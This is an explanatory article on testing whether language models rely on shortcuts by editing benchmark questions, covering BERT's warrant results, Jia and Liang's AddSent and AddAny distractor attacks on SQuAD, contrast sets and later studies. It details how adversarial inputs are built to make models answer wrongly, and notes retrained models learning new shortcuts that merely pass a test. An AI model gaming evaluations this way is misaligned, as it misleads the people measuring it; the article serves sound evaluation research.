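# Editing benchmark questions to find out whether a model relies on shortcuts

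## Why a benchmark score cannot tell a rule from a shortcut

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item in it consists of a question and its accepted answer, called the key. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. Such scores remain the main evidence for claims that a model understands language, according to *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of how large language models handle damaged questions.

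An accuracy score measures how often a model answers correctly, not how it reaches its answers. The model may be following the rule, using the features that determine the correct answer, in which case its answers stay correct when only other features change. Or it may be using a shortcut, relying on a cue that correlates with the correct answer in the benchmark but doesn't determine it. A tester can find out which by editing the questions and checking whether the model's answers change when the correct answers do and otherwise stay the same.

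### Stars, moons and the word "not"

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions of the stars and moons rather than their shapes.

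Standard testing could not have caught this. Developers normally split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so a regularity in one part also appears in the other. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that solve both parts of the star-and-moon set: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three earn high scores on pictures from the same source, so adding more such pictures would not show which rule a model uses. To find that out, the tester needs pictures on which the rules give different answers.

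In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Each test item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

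Niven and Kao then looked for words that hint at the right answer. Across the whole dataset, "not" appears in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and in 61% of those, the warrant with "not" is correct. A model that followed this weak cue and guessed on the other items would score about 57%, so "not" cannot account for 77% by itself. They also found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and phrases such as "will not". But finding a cue in a benchmark does not show that a given model uses it, a point that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes about tests in which a model sees only part of each item.

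So Niven and Kao built a set on which no such word could help. For every item they added a copy with the claim negated and the right warrant switched, so that any word favouring the right warrant in the original favours the wrong one in the copy. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. BERT's best score on the combined set was 53% and its mean was 50%, no better than chance. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about comprehending arguments. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the copies also require the model to handle a negated claim, but the 77% can no longer count as evidence of comprehension.

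### Three models with the same score

Editing questions can separate models that have the same accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a cue points to the right answer on 900 of them and to a wrong answer on the other 100. Model A always follows the cue. Model B applies the rule but gets 100 items wrong. Both score 90%.

A tester now edits every item so that the cue points to a wrong answer, while the right answer stays the same. Model A scores 0%. Model B, which never used the cue, still scores 90%. Model C follows the cue on a representative half of the items and applies the rule to the other half, where it makes errors at the same rate as Model B. Before the edit, it gets 450 items right in each half. After the edit, it gets none right in the first half and still gets 450 right in the second.

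| Model | How it answers | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always by the cue | 90% | 0% |
| B | By the rule, with slips | 90% | 90% |
| C | Half by the cue, half by the rule | 90% | 45% |

A model that follows the cue on a share *s* of the items will score 90% × (1 − *s*) after the edit. A tester who saw a score of 45% could estimate *s* as one half.

The calculation assumes that the edit changes the cue the model uses. If A relied on some other word, its score would not move. The edit must also make that cue point to a wrong answer on every item, including the 100 where it already did, and leave the answer keys correct. It must do nothing else. If the new wording made the questions harder to read, B would make more mistakes without using any shortcut. The models must also use the same methods as before, and C's half must be representative, or the two halves would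 not contribute 450 right answers each. Real edits meet these conditions only in part, so a drop in score alone does not settle whether a model relies on a shortcut.

A tester can also scramble a cue instead of reversing it, so that it points to the right answer half the time. With two possible answers per item, A would then score 50%, as BERT did.

### The adversary and its score

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, formally define an adversary as a function *A* that takes an item, and optionally the model under test, and returns a new item. The adversary may be a person, a set of fixed instructions or a search program, as long as it edits items to make a model answer wrongly.

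Write *x* for the question together with any text that belongs to it, *y* for the key, *f* for the model and *D* for the test set, which has |*D*| items. Let *v* be the mark for one answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Jia and Liang use a mark that gives partial credit to answers that share words with the key.) Standard accuracy is the average mark on the original items:

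$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} v\big((x,y),\,f\big)$$

Adversarial accuracy is the average mark on the same items after the adversary has edited them:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} v\big(A(x,y,f),\,f\big)$$

An adversary that doesn't use the model *f* gives every model the same edited items, as with A, B and C above. An adversary that uses *f* can try several edits of an item and keep whichever produces the worst answer, so the score is usually lower. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the adversary. If one model scores 60% against a mild adversary and another scores 40% against a harsh one, those figures don't show which model is better.

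Jia and Liang set two requirements. The new item must be valid, meaning that a person would judge the new key to be the correct answer to the new question. If an edit made the keys of 100 random items in the example above wrong, Model B's score would drop from 90% to about 81% because of the wrong keys alone. The new item must also be close to the original, since otherwise the tester is comparing performance on two unrelated questions. Closeness is the looser requirement. For images, researchers can limit how much any pixel changes, and a small enough change doesn't affect what the picture shows. In text, however, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph.

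### Answers that move, and answers that stay put

Some edits leave an item's correct answer unchanged, and others give it a new, known correct answer. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when it should not, as when invisible noise added to a photograph changes an image classifier's label, and overstable if its answer stays the same when it should change.

Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences look alike but report different events, and an overstable model treats them as the same. Overstability describes how a model handles meaning, so a tester cannot always identify it from whether the model's answer changed. When Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to paragraphs, the models' answers changed even though the correct answers had not. This was still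 overstability, because the models mistook a sentence about something else for one that answered the question.

Overstability is easy to miss, because a model that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect score on any benchmark where that answer is always right. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Counting how often models answer "drive" to more questions of this kind would not show whether they had recognised that the car has to be there. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk*, a model would also answer "drive" if it had merely learned that driving is the safe choice. They therefore change one fact, so that the person is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card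 and the answer should become "walk".

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs of questions, which needed no specialist knowledge. They had human raters check the pairs and ran ten capable models on both versions. When the hidden requirement no longer applied, the models still chose the option it would have called for in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the versions where the requirement applied, with a score that rounds to 100%, but fourth when both versions counted.

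### Testing from outside

All of this can be done with black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs but not see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the gradients (which show how the model's results would shift if its weights or input shifted slightly) or the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as a typical case. Papers differ on whether a tester who can see the probability of each answer still has black-box access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts this as a form of black-box access, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes such probabilities as grey-box information. Casper and colleagues also object that there are far too many possible inputs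 to try them all, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Editing a question to target a suspected cue is one such guess.

Because the only evidence is a model's answers, "rule-following" has to be a claim about behaviour. Two models that gave the same answers to every possible item would be classified the same way, even if they worked differently inside. When Li and colleagues describe an answer as right for the wrong reason, they likewise mean that the model answers correctly before the edit but not after it, and they make no claim about the computation behind the answer.

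A model may also do well without using the rule or a cue, because it has seen the items before. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. Large language models train on text from across the web, where many benchmarks are available, and a tester with black-box access cannot search that text for them. Edits can help reveal memorisation, since a model that recalls an old answer may keep giving it after the correct answer has changed. But if a model keeps its score when the tester damages the questions, either memory or shortcuts could be the reason. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it covers, on items they had not seen, so memory cannot fully explain that pattern.

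### Earlier versions of the idea, and the security version

In *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, Smith (2012) proposed an evaluation with two opposed roles. One participant corrupts a real sentence. The other sees both versions in random order and has to pick out the fake, and is scored on the share of pairs it gets right. Smith saw that the corruption must be neither too subtle nor too crude. A corrupter that merely copied the sentence would hold every opponent to 50%, and one that strung letters together with no knowledge of the language would be easy to beat. Jia and Liang, who cite Smith, also use two opposed roles, but their model has to answer the edited question rather than detect the edit.

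The practice of changing one word to change the answer has a separate source. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted a replacement for the Turing test that a program could not pass by evasive conversation. In one item, a trophy will not go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the program must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the word order and vocabulary stay almost the same. Jia and Liang cite a later paper by Levesque, *On Our Best Behaviour* (2013), both for the challenge and for the long-standing problem of measuring how intelligently a computer behaves.

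Levesque and colleagues knew that the swap could fail to expose a shortcut. In a sentence where a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so fast, a model could pick the racecar just because it associates "fast" with racecars. Changing "fast" to "slow" makes the bus the right answer, but the association may well shift to the bus too, so a model that relied on association could get both versions right. They also noted that the test would work only as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web. Language models later started to do suspiciously well on the schemas, and Geirhos and colleagues report that closer scrutiny found more opportunities for shortcuts than the designers had foreseen.

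In computer security, an adversary is an actual opponent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to a working system to get the predictions they want. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this security motive from two others. The first is to find out how a system behaves in the worst case. Random trials are bad at this because if a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random runs have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. The second is to measure progress towards human-level abilities, and the search for shortcuts mostly serves this purpose.

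Which edits are useful depends on their purpose. A spammer only needs to get a message past the filter, and can use a string of nonsense words if that works. Someone testing for shortcuts needs edited questions that people can still answer, edits that target a suspected cue, and an average over many items. The tester learns something whether the model withstands the edit or fails. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complain that most research on adversarial text mixes these purposes, so a reader often has to work out from the edits which question a paper has answered.

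## A complete test: distracting sentences in reading comprehension

In 2017, Jia and Liang ran a complete test of this kind. They picked a shortcut they suspected models of using and designed edits to expose it. They then checked that people could still answer the edited questions, traced where the models' wrong answers came from, and tried to remove the weakness through training. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still test newer models on the same edits.

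### SQuAD and the suspected shortcut

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with one paragraph. The answer is always a word or phrase in that paragraph, and the model's task is to pick it out.

Models often pick a word too many or too few, so researchers usually score SQuAD with F1, a measure that gives partial credit. Precision, *P*, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the key. Recall, *R*, is the share of the words in the key that also occur in the model's answer. F1 combines the two:

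$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the key is "John Elway" and a model answers "quarterback John Elway", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8. An answer that shares no words with the key scores 0. Published scores are averages over all the questions, multiplied by 100. Some papers instead report exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the key. When Jia and Liang wrote, the best system had an F1 of 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

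One SQuAD paragraph mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A program could answer by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning a person's name from it. Jia and Liang cite earlier work arguing that this kind of matching, on keywords and answer type, is enough for many SQuAD questions. It works because a paragraph rarely contains two sentences that resemble the question.

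So Jia and Liang supplied a second one by adding this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The sentence is about a different man and a different game, and it doesn't give anyone's age, so the right answer is still John Elway. BiDAF Ensemble, one of the stronger models, answered "John Elway" before the edit and "Jeff Dean" after it.

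### How AddSent writes a sentence

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph instead of rewording it, because automatic paraphrasing was too unreliable to keep the answer keys correct. Adding a sentence leaves the original text, the question and the key unchanged, and the edit is valid as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict the key. They put the sentence at the end because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it stands for.

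Their main adversary, AddSent, works in four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, which represents words as points in space and puts words with similar uses close together. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
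2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and wrote one fake answer for each. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Correct the statement. Five crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, each edit it separately. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the key.

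The first step keeps the edit valid. The new sentence answers a different question, so it should not contradict the right answer to the original question, even if the two questions share many words.

Up to five versions of each sentence remain. AddSent tries all of them on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires access only to the model's answers. If the first step finds no word to change, or the crowdworkers reject every version, AddSent leaves the item unchanged and still counts it towards the adversarial score. The AddOneSent variant adds one of the remaining versions at random, without testing them on the model.

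### Gibberish found by trial and error

AddAny, the harshest of their adversaries, adds a string of words that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever most reduces the model's expected F1 score. For a ten-word question, one pass through the string takes about 300 trials. AddAny stops as soon as the model's answer shares no word with the correct answer. If that hasn't happened after three passes, it starts four more strings and works on all five at once for up to three more passes.

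This search needs the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, because most single-word changes leave the top answer the same and so don't show which direction to search in. AddAny typically ends with a meaningless string full of words from the question. Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, the same search restricted to the 1,000 most frequent English words, to find out whether they could distract a model without taking words from the question.

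### The scores

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random and developed their adversaries on four models: single and ensemble versions of two neural network designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. In an ensemble, several networks answer jointly. The four models' average F1 was 75.7 on the original questions and fell to 31.3 under AddSent, 46.1 under AddCommon and 6.7 under AddAny.

Adversaries developed on four models might work only on those four, so Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve published models they had not used during development. Every model's score fell, and the average across all sixteen dropped from 75.4 to 36.4. The ranking of the models also changed. The ReasoNet ensemble led on the original questions with 81.1 but scored 39.4 under AddSent, while the single version of Mnemonic Reader went from 78.5 to 46.6, the highest adversarial score of the sixteen. Jia and Liang suggest,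 without having tested it, that Mnemonic Reader did better because one of its layers links distant parts of a paragraph, which may help it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

Comparing AddAny with AddCommon gives a rough measure of how much the question's own words matter. Both use the same search and produce nonsense, but only AddAny can use words from the question, and it pushed the average score 39 points lower than AddCommon did. Some of that gap may come from AddAny having more words to try at each position. AddCommon also shows that keyword matching doesn't explain all of the models' errors, because ordinary words lowered the four models' average by almost 30 points once a search had arranged them in the worst way.

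### Could people still answer?

A model's low score is weak evidence that it relies on shortcuts if the added sentences also mislead people. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each original and edited question, and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original questions, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

The 13.1-point drop in the human score under AddSent overstates how much the added sentences confused people. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of an item, each answered by a different group of people. Even if the question were unedited, five groups would produce at least one mistake more often than one group would. AddOneSent uses only one version of each item, so its human score of 89.2, a drop of only 3.4 points, is a fairer measure. The sixteen models average 46.6 on AddOneSent, a drop of almost 29 points.

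Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen items on which AddSent had turned a right answer from BiDAF Ensemble into a wrong one. One added sentence contradicted the answer key because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning. Seven sentences had small grammatical errors, such as subject-verb disagreement, but none was hard to understand. In a separate check of 100 AddAny failures, they found no contradictions. Invalid edits could therefore explain only a tiny part of the drop.

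### Where the wrong answers came from

The models might have done worse because the paragraphs were longer, or because an odd final sentence affected their performance in some way unrelated to matching words. If so, their wrong answers should have come from all over the paragraph, with about one in six coming from the added sentence in a six-sentence paragraph. A model that picks the sentence most like the question should instead take its wrong answers from the added sentence, which Jia and Liang wrote to resemble the question.

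To find out, they looked at items that a model had answered exactly right before the edit and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the model's new answer came from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, which fits the view that most human errors were ordinary slips. This is the best evidence in the study for the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts this pattern of model errors and general confusion does not. Some errors plainly came from matching words. When the question was how Kenya curbs corruption and the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", the model answered "corruption".

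The result does not show which feature of the added sentences misled the models. Most of these sentences used words from the question, contained an answer of the expected type and came at the end of the paragraph, and any of these features could have contributed.

The share of errors attributed to the distracting sentence depends on which errors researchers count. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) attribute only 20.7% of the model ELECTRA-small's errors on AddSent to the distracting sentence. But they counted every error, including those the model would have made without the edit, and another 30.6% were partial answers such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". Jia and Liang counted only answers that changed from right to wrong, so the two percentages can't be compared.

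The questions that the models still answered correctly are also consistent with word matching. Among BiDAF Ensemble's successes under AddSent, 41.5% of the questions shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% among its failures. A real sentence that repeats the question's wording can match the question more closely than the fake one does. Questions of eight words or fewer also made up 32.7% of the successes but 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, which may remove most of the fake sentence's resemblance to a short question but leaves nearly all the wording of a long one. A correct answer under AddSent therefore does not prove that a model understood the paragraph, since it could have matched words instead.

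Jia and Liang then tested each of the four models on sentences that AddSent had selected to fool one of the others. BiDAF Ensemble, for example, scored between 37.4 and 39.1 on these, compared with 34.2 on the sentences selected to fool it and 46.9 on sentences that AddOneSent chose at random. In every pairing, sentences selected against one model lowered another model's score more than random sentences did, which suggests that the models shared a weakness. AddAny's strings transferred less well. BiDAF Ensemble scored 2.7 on the strings found for it but 46.4 to 60.9 on those found for the other models, so much of AddAny's effect depended on quirks of the particular model.

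### Retraining removed the symptom

If models fail on misleading sentences because they have never seen any, training on some should help. Jia and Liang generated one for each training question, without crowdworkers because of the cost. They trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the enlarged set and another on the original data alone. The extra training raised the AddSent score from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered the score on ordinary questions by less than a point.

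They then changed the adversary. The new version, AddSentMod, used different fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" replacing "Jeff Dean" as the stock person, and put the misleading sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of the copy trained without misleading sentences. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both would be new shortcuts that happened to work against AddSent. If they had stopped at the earlier score of 70.4, they could have concluded that the model had learned to read more carefully.

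AddSentMod changes the position and the fake answers together, so it can't show which one the retrained model relied on. Later work suggests that position is at least part of the answer. *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes training ELECTRA-small on paragraphs with one to five misleading sentences at the end. Training with one sentence did not carry over well to other versions of the test, but training with four or five did, except when a single misleading sentence came at the start of the paragraph. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) offers a simple check for this, shuffling all the sentences in each edited paragraph so that the distractor's position is no longer a clue. Shuffling can also break the links between sentences that Jia and Liang tried to protect, so a fair comparison needs shuffled paragraphs without distractors too.

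The same caution applies to the best retraining result from 2026. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) on a mixture of ordinary questions and AddSent examples, and added a training method that targets confusion between names. The model's exact-match score on AddSent rose from 68.9 to 89.9, within a point of its 90.7 on ordinary SQuAD. They evaluated it on AddSent, ordinary SQuAD and a manual check of adversarial samples. AddSent supplied both the training examples and the main test, the same overlap that made the retrained BiDAF look so good. Model size also mattered. The much smaller ELECTRA-small gained about 13 points on AddSent from the same kind of mixture but lost 15 on ordinary questions.

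### How newer models do

A single misleading sentence still lowers newer models' scores, but by much less than it did in 2017. In *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on existing sets of edited SQuAD questions. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, fell from 92.4 to 77.7 on AddSent. It lost less than two points on AddAny, but this is weak evidence of how it would do if a new search targeted it, because AddAny's strings work best on the model that the search targeted.

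Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested OpenAI's models of the time on a software toolkit's version of AddSent. With three worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's F1 score fell from 89.6 to 68.0 when the distractors were added. Paraphrasing the questions by machine-translating them into another language and back lowered its score by only 7.5 points. With no worked examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored just 55.3 on the *unedited* questions, largely because it tended to reply in full sentences and F1 penalises the extra words. With three examples it scored 80.7.

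| Model | Measure | Original | With distractor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models (Jia and Liang) | F1 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| text-davinci-003 (Ye and colleagues) | F1 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (Ye and colleagues) | F1 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| OPT-13B (Liu and colleagues) | F1 | 78.6 | 63.7 | 14.9 |
| RoBERTa-large (Liu and colleagues) | F1 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 14.7 |
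| ELECTRA-base, before retraining (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh) | Exact match | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 |

These rows show a trend, but they can't be used to rank the models, because the studies used different sets of edited questions and exact match is stricter than F1. A model can also score higher on AddSent just by getting better at SQuAD in general. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) gives that as the main reason for the high AddSent score of its best BERT model. Contamination is another problem for recent large language models. Jia and Liang published their data in 2017, and a model trained on it may have memorized the answers, or at least learned to reject fake answers such as "Jeff Dean".

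Studies of stronger models have used more convincing distractors and longer texts. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require several facts. GPT-4's F1 fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when the text included four made-up paragraphs that followed a parallel chain of facts. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a distractor for each question and tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On two sets of questions that draw on several documents, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model for much of 2025, fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. A random document lowered its scores by only two or three points.

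These losses are larger than those of most of the 2017 models, but the results vary too much for word matching alone to explain them. On a third set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points to the tailored distractors. On the first set, DeepSeek-R1 lost 7 points to tailored distractors and 29 to a random document, the reverse of what word matching predicts. The studies also differ in how they checked validity: Lee and colleagues describe filtering out distractors that would help with the question, while Jia and Liang's crowdworkers removed sentences that contradicted the answer key. A document that stated a false answer as fact could pass Lee and colleagues' filter. A model misled by it would be relying on a bad source, which is a different fault from mistaking one event for another.

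Jia and Liang did not test an unrelated sentence of the same length, so they could not separate the effect of resemblance from that of extra text. Several experiments from 2026 do. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the length of the text fixed and replaced repetitions of "The grass is green" with passages that looked relevant to the question. The first tenth of these passages accounted for a disproportionate share of the total drop in performance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used a retrieval task with 50 distractors and varied only how many of them a model could easily confuse with the target. Accuracy was 15 out of 15 with no confusable distractors, 10 with one, 5 with two and 0 with all 50. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but a fall from 15 to 5 with no change in the number of distractors is hard to attribute to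 chance or length.

A tester can also remove the word matches that help a model find the answer. *NOLIMA* (2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the sentence containing the answer, so a model has to connect them through general knowledge. It tested twelve models that accept very long texts, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that scores fell as the texts grew longer. Models that pass ordinary tests of searching long texts may therefore owe part of their success to repeated words.

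The closest recent counterpart to Jia and Liang's experiment is *EXCISE* (2026), which uses medical questions. Each patient's case contains one distracting sentence that points towards a wrong option. The researchers blocked single sentences and counted how often the model's answer changed. Blocking the distractor changed the answer in 31% to 42% of the questions, compared with 8% to 10% for an ordinary sentence from the case. They then added a distractor from another patient's case, chosen to share no content word with any answer option. Blocking that sentence changed the answer in only 10% to 14% of the questions, so a distractor with no link to the options had little influence.

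## Choosing an edit that separates the rule from the shortcut

As with the stars and moons, a question is informative only where the rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. Before running the model on an edited question, the tester therefore works out both answers, in three steps:

1. Name the cue as exactly as possible.
2. Write down the answer that the rule gives after the edit, and the answer that the cue gives.
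3. Keep the edit only if the two answers differ.

In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. One suspected shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the hypothesis appears word for word inside the premise. Suppose the hypothesis is "The senators contacted the artists" and the premise is the same sentence with "yesterday" at the end. Changing "artists" to "bankers" in both sentences is useless, since the rule and the shortcut both still give "yes". Changing the premise to "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" separates them. The shortcut still gives "yes" because the hypothesis appears in the premise word for word, but the right answer is now "no" because the authors did the contacting.

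Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested models on both kinds of item in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a Meta model from 2023, scored 99.7% where the cue and the rule agreed and 6.0% where they didn't. The set contained equal numbers of each, so the overall score of about 53% would have looked like guessing. The model wasn't answering "yes" to everything, which would have produced much the same split, because it correctly answered "no" 42% of the time when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words. GPT-4 had the same weakness to a smaller degree, scoring 95.8% and 73.5% on the word-for-word items.

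The same study, Shortcut Suite, shows why the tester also needs a control edit, one of the same size and form that leaves the suspected cue unchanged. Yuan and colleagues suspected that models link words such as "not" with contradiction, so they added truisms such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, which cannot change the right answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. But accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when the added truisms had no "not", such as "red is red" repeated five times. Much of the first drop may therefore come from the strange extra text. A closer control would have added a single "and red is red" in the same place.

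The rule's prediction depends on the task as well as the edit. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same set of small edits, from typos to dialect, to four tasks, and people checked the edits and updated the answer keys. In "Rice beat Texas, even though they were the best team", "they" means Texas. If "beat" becomes "did not beat", "they" means Rice. If the task is only to pick out the names, the same edit doesn't change the answer. Adding negation lowered six models' scores at spotting contradictions in dialogue by 19 to 30 points, on a scale that gives more weight to losses from a high starting score, but hardly affected most of them at finding names. Changing capital letters lowered the three older models' scores by 11 to 17 points on names and almost not at all on dialogue, as one would expect if they used capitals as a cue for names.

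### What each kind of edit can show

| Edit | What the rule predicts | If the model does as predicted | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving: change something irrelevant | The same answer | It did not depend on what changed. It may also ignore what matters. | It reacted to something irrelevant, or the edit made the question harder. |
| Answer-changing: change a fact that fixes the answer | The new answer | It responded to that fact, or to a cue that changed along with it. | It missed the change, kept an old answer, or found the new question harder. |
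| Added distractor, as in AddSent | The same answer | This distractor did not mislead it. Another might. | If the wrong answer comes from the distractor, matching is likely. Otherwise it may be general confusion. |
| Removal of information the answer needs | Accuracy no better than guessing | What remains does not give the answer away, at least to this model. | A cue, memory, or information the tester overlooked is enough to answer. |

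The first row contains a trap. Suppose a question has a part *r* that fixes the answer and a part *i* that is irrelevant, and the model's answer is *f*(*r*, *i*). Answer-preserving edits of this kind change only *i*, so passing them all shows that

$$f(r,i')=f(r,i)$$

for every *i′* the tester tried. A model that ignores *r* can meet this condition perfectly, as one that always answered "drive" to the car-wash questions would. To catch it, the tester has to change *r*. The opposite mistake is possible too. On yes-or-no questions, a model that switches its answer after any edit at all will pass every answer-changing test that starts from a correct answer. Only the two kinds of edit together, preferably on the same items, rule out both.

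### Invariance tests and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance tests use edits that should not change the answer, while its directional expectation tests use edits that should change it in a known direction. Neither requires the correct answer to the original question, because the tester compares the model's outputs before and after the edit.

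Two CheckList tests ask a model whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and differ only in whether a name changes in both questions or in one. In the invariance test, "Hillary Clinton" becomes "Nicole Perez" in both questions, so the answer should stay the same. In the directional test, "Donald Trump" becomes "John Green" in only one question, so the two can no longer be duplicates. A model that ignored names and compared only the other words would pass the first test and fail the second, so a tester who ran only the invariance test would miss this shortcut. BERT failed 11.8% of the invariance cases and 35.1% of the directional cases, and RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1%, although both scored about 91% on the benchmark.

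Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, concentrated on answer-changing edits. They asked experts, mostly the people who had built the benchmark, to make small changes to test items that would usually change the correct answer while keeping any wording cues. A contrast set is the group of edited items around one original. One original item pairs two photographs with a sentence about "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs", and the model must say whether the sentence is true. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. On this benchmark, the model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but it got the original and all its variants right in only 30.1% of the sets.

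Scoring whole sets can reveal a shortcut that separate scores don't show. Gardner and colleagues edited sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, "with" belongs to "demanded". A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences right. If its successes on the two were unrelated, it would have got both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so only 17.3% of the time. One would expect this shortfall from a parser that relies on "demanded talks with" and makes little use of the words that follow.

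An edit can change the correct answer and still fail the third step of the procedure, as the swap of "fast" for "slow" in the racecar sentence does. In one of the film reviews that Gardner and colleagues edited, the comedy originally "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the new version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious", and the film "creates a deep connection". The correct answer changes from negative to positive, but a model that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would change its answer too. BERT classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of the film-review pairs, but success on pairs like this one is not evidence against word counting.

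### Letting a solver work out the new answer

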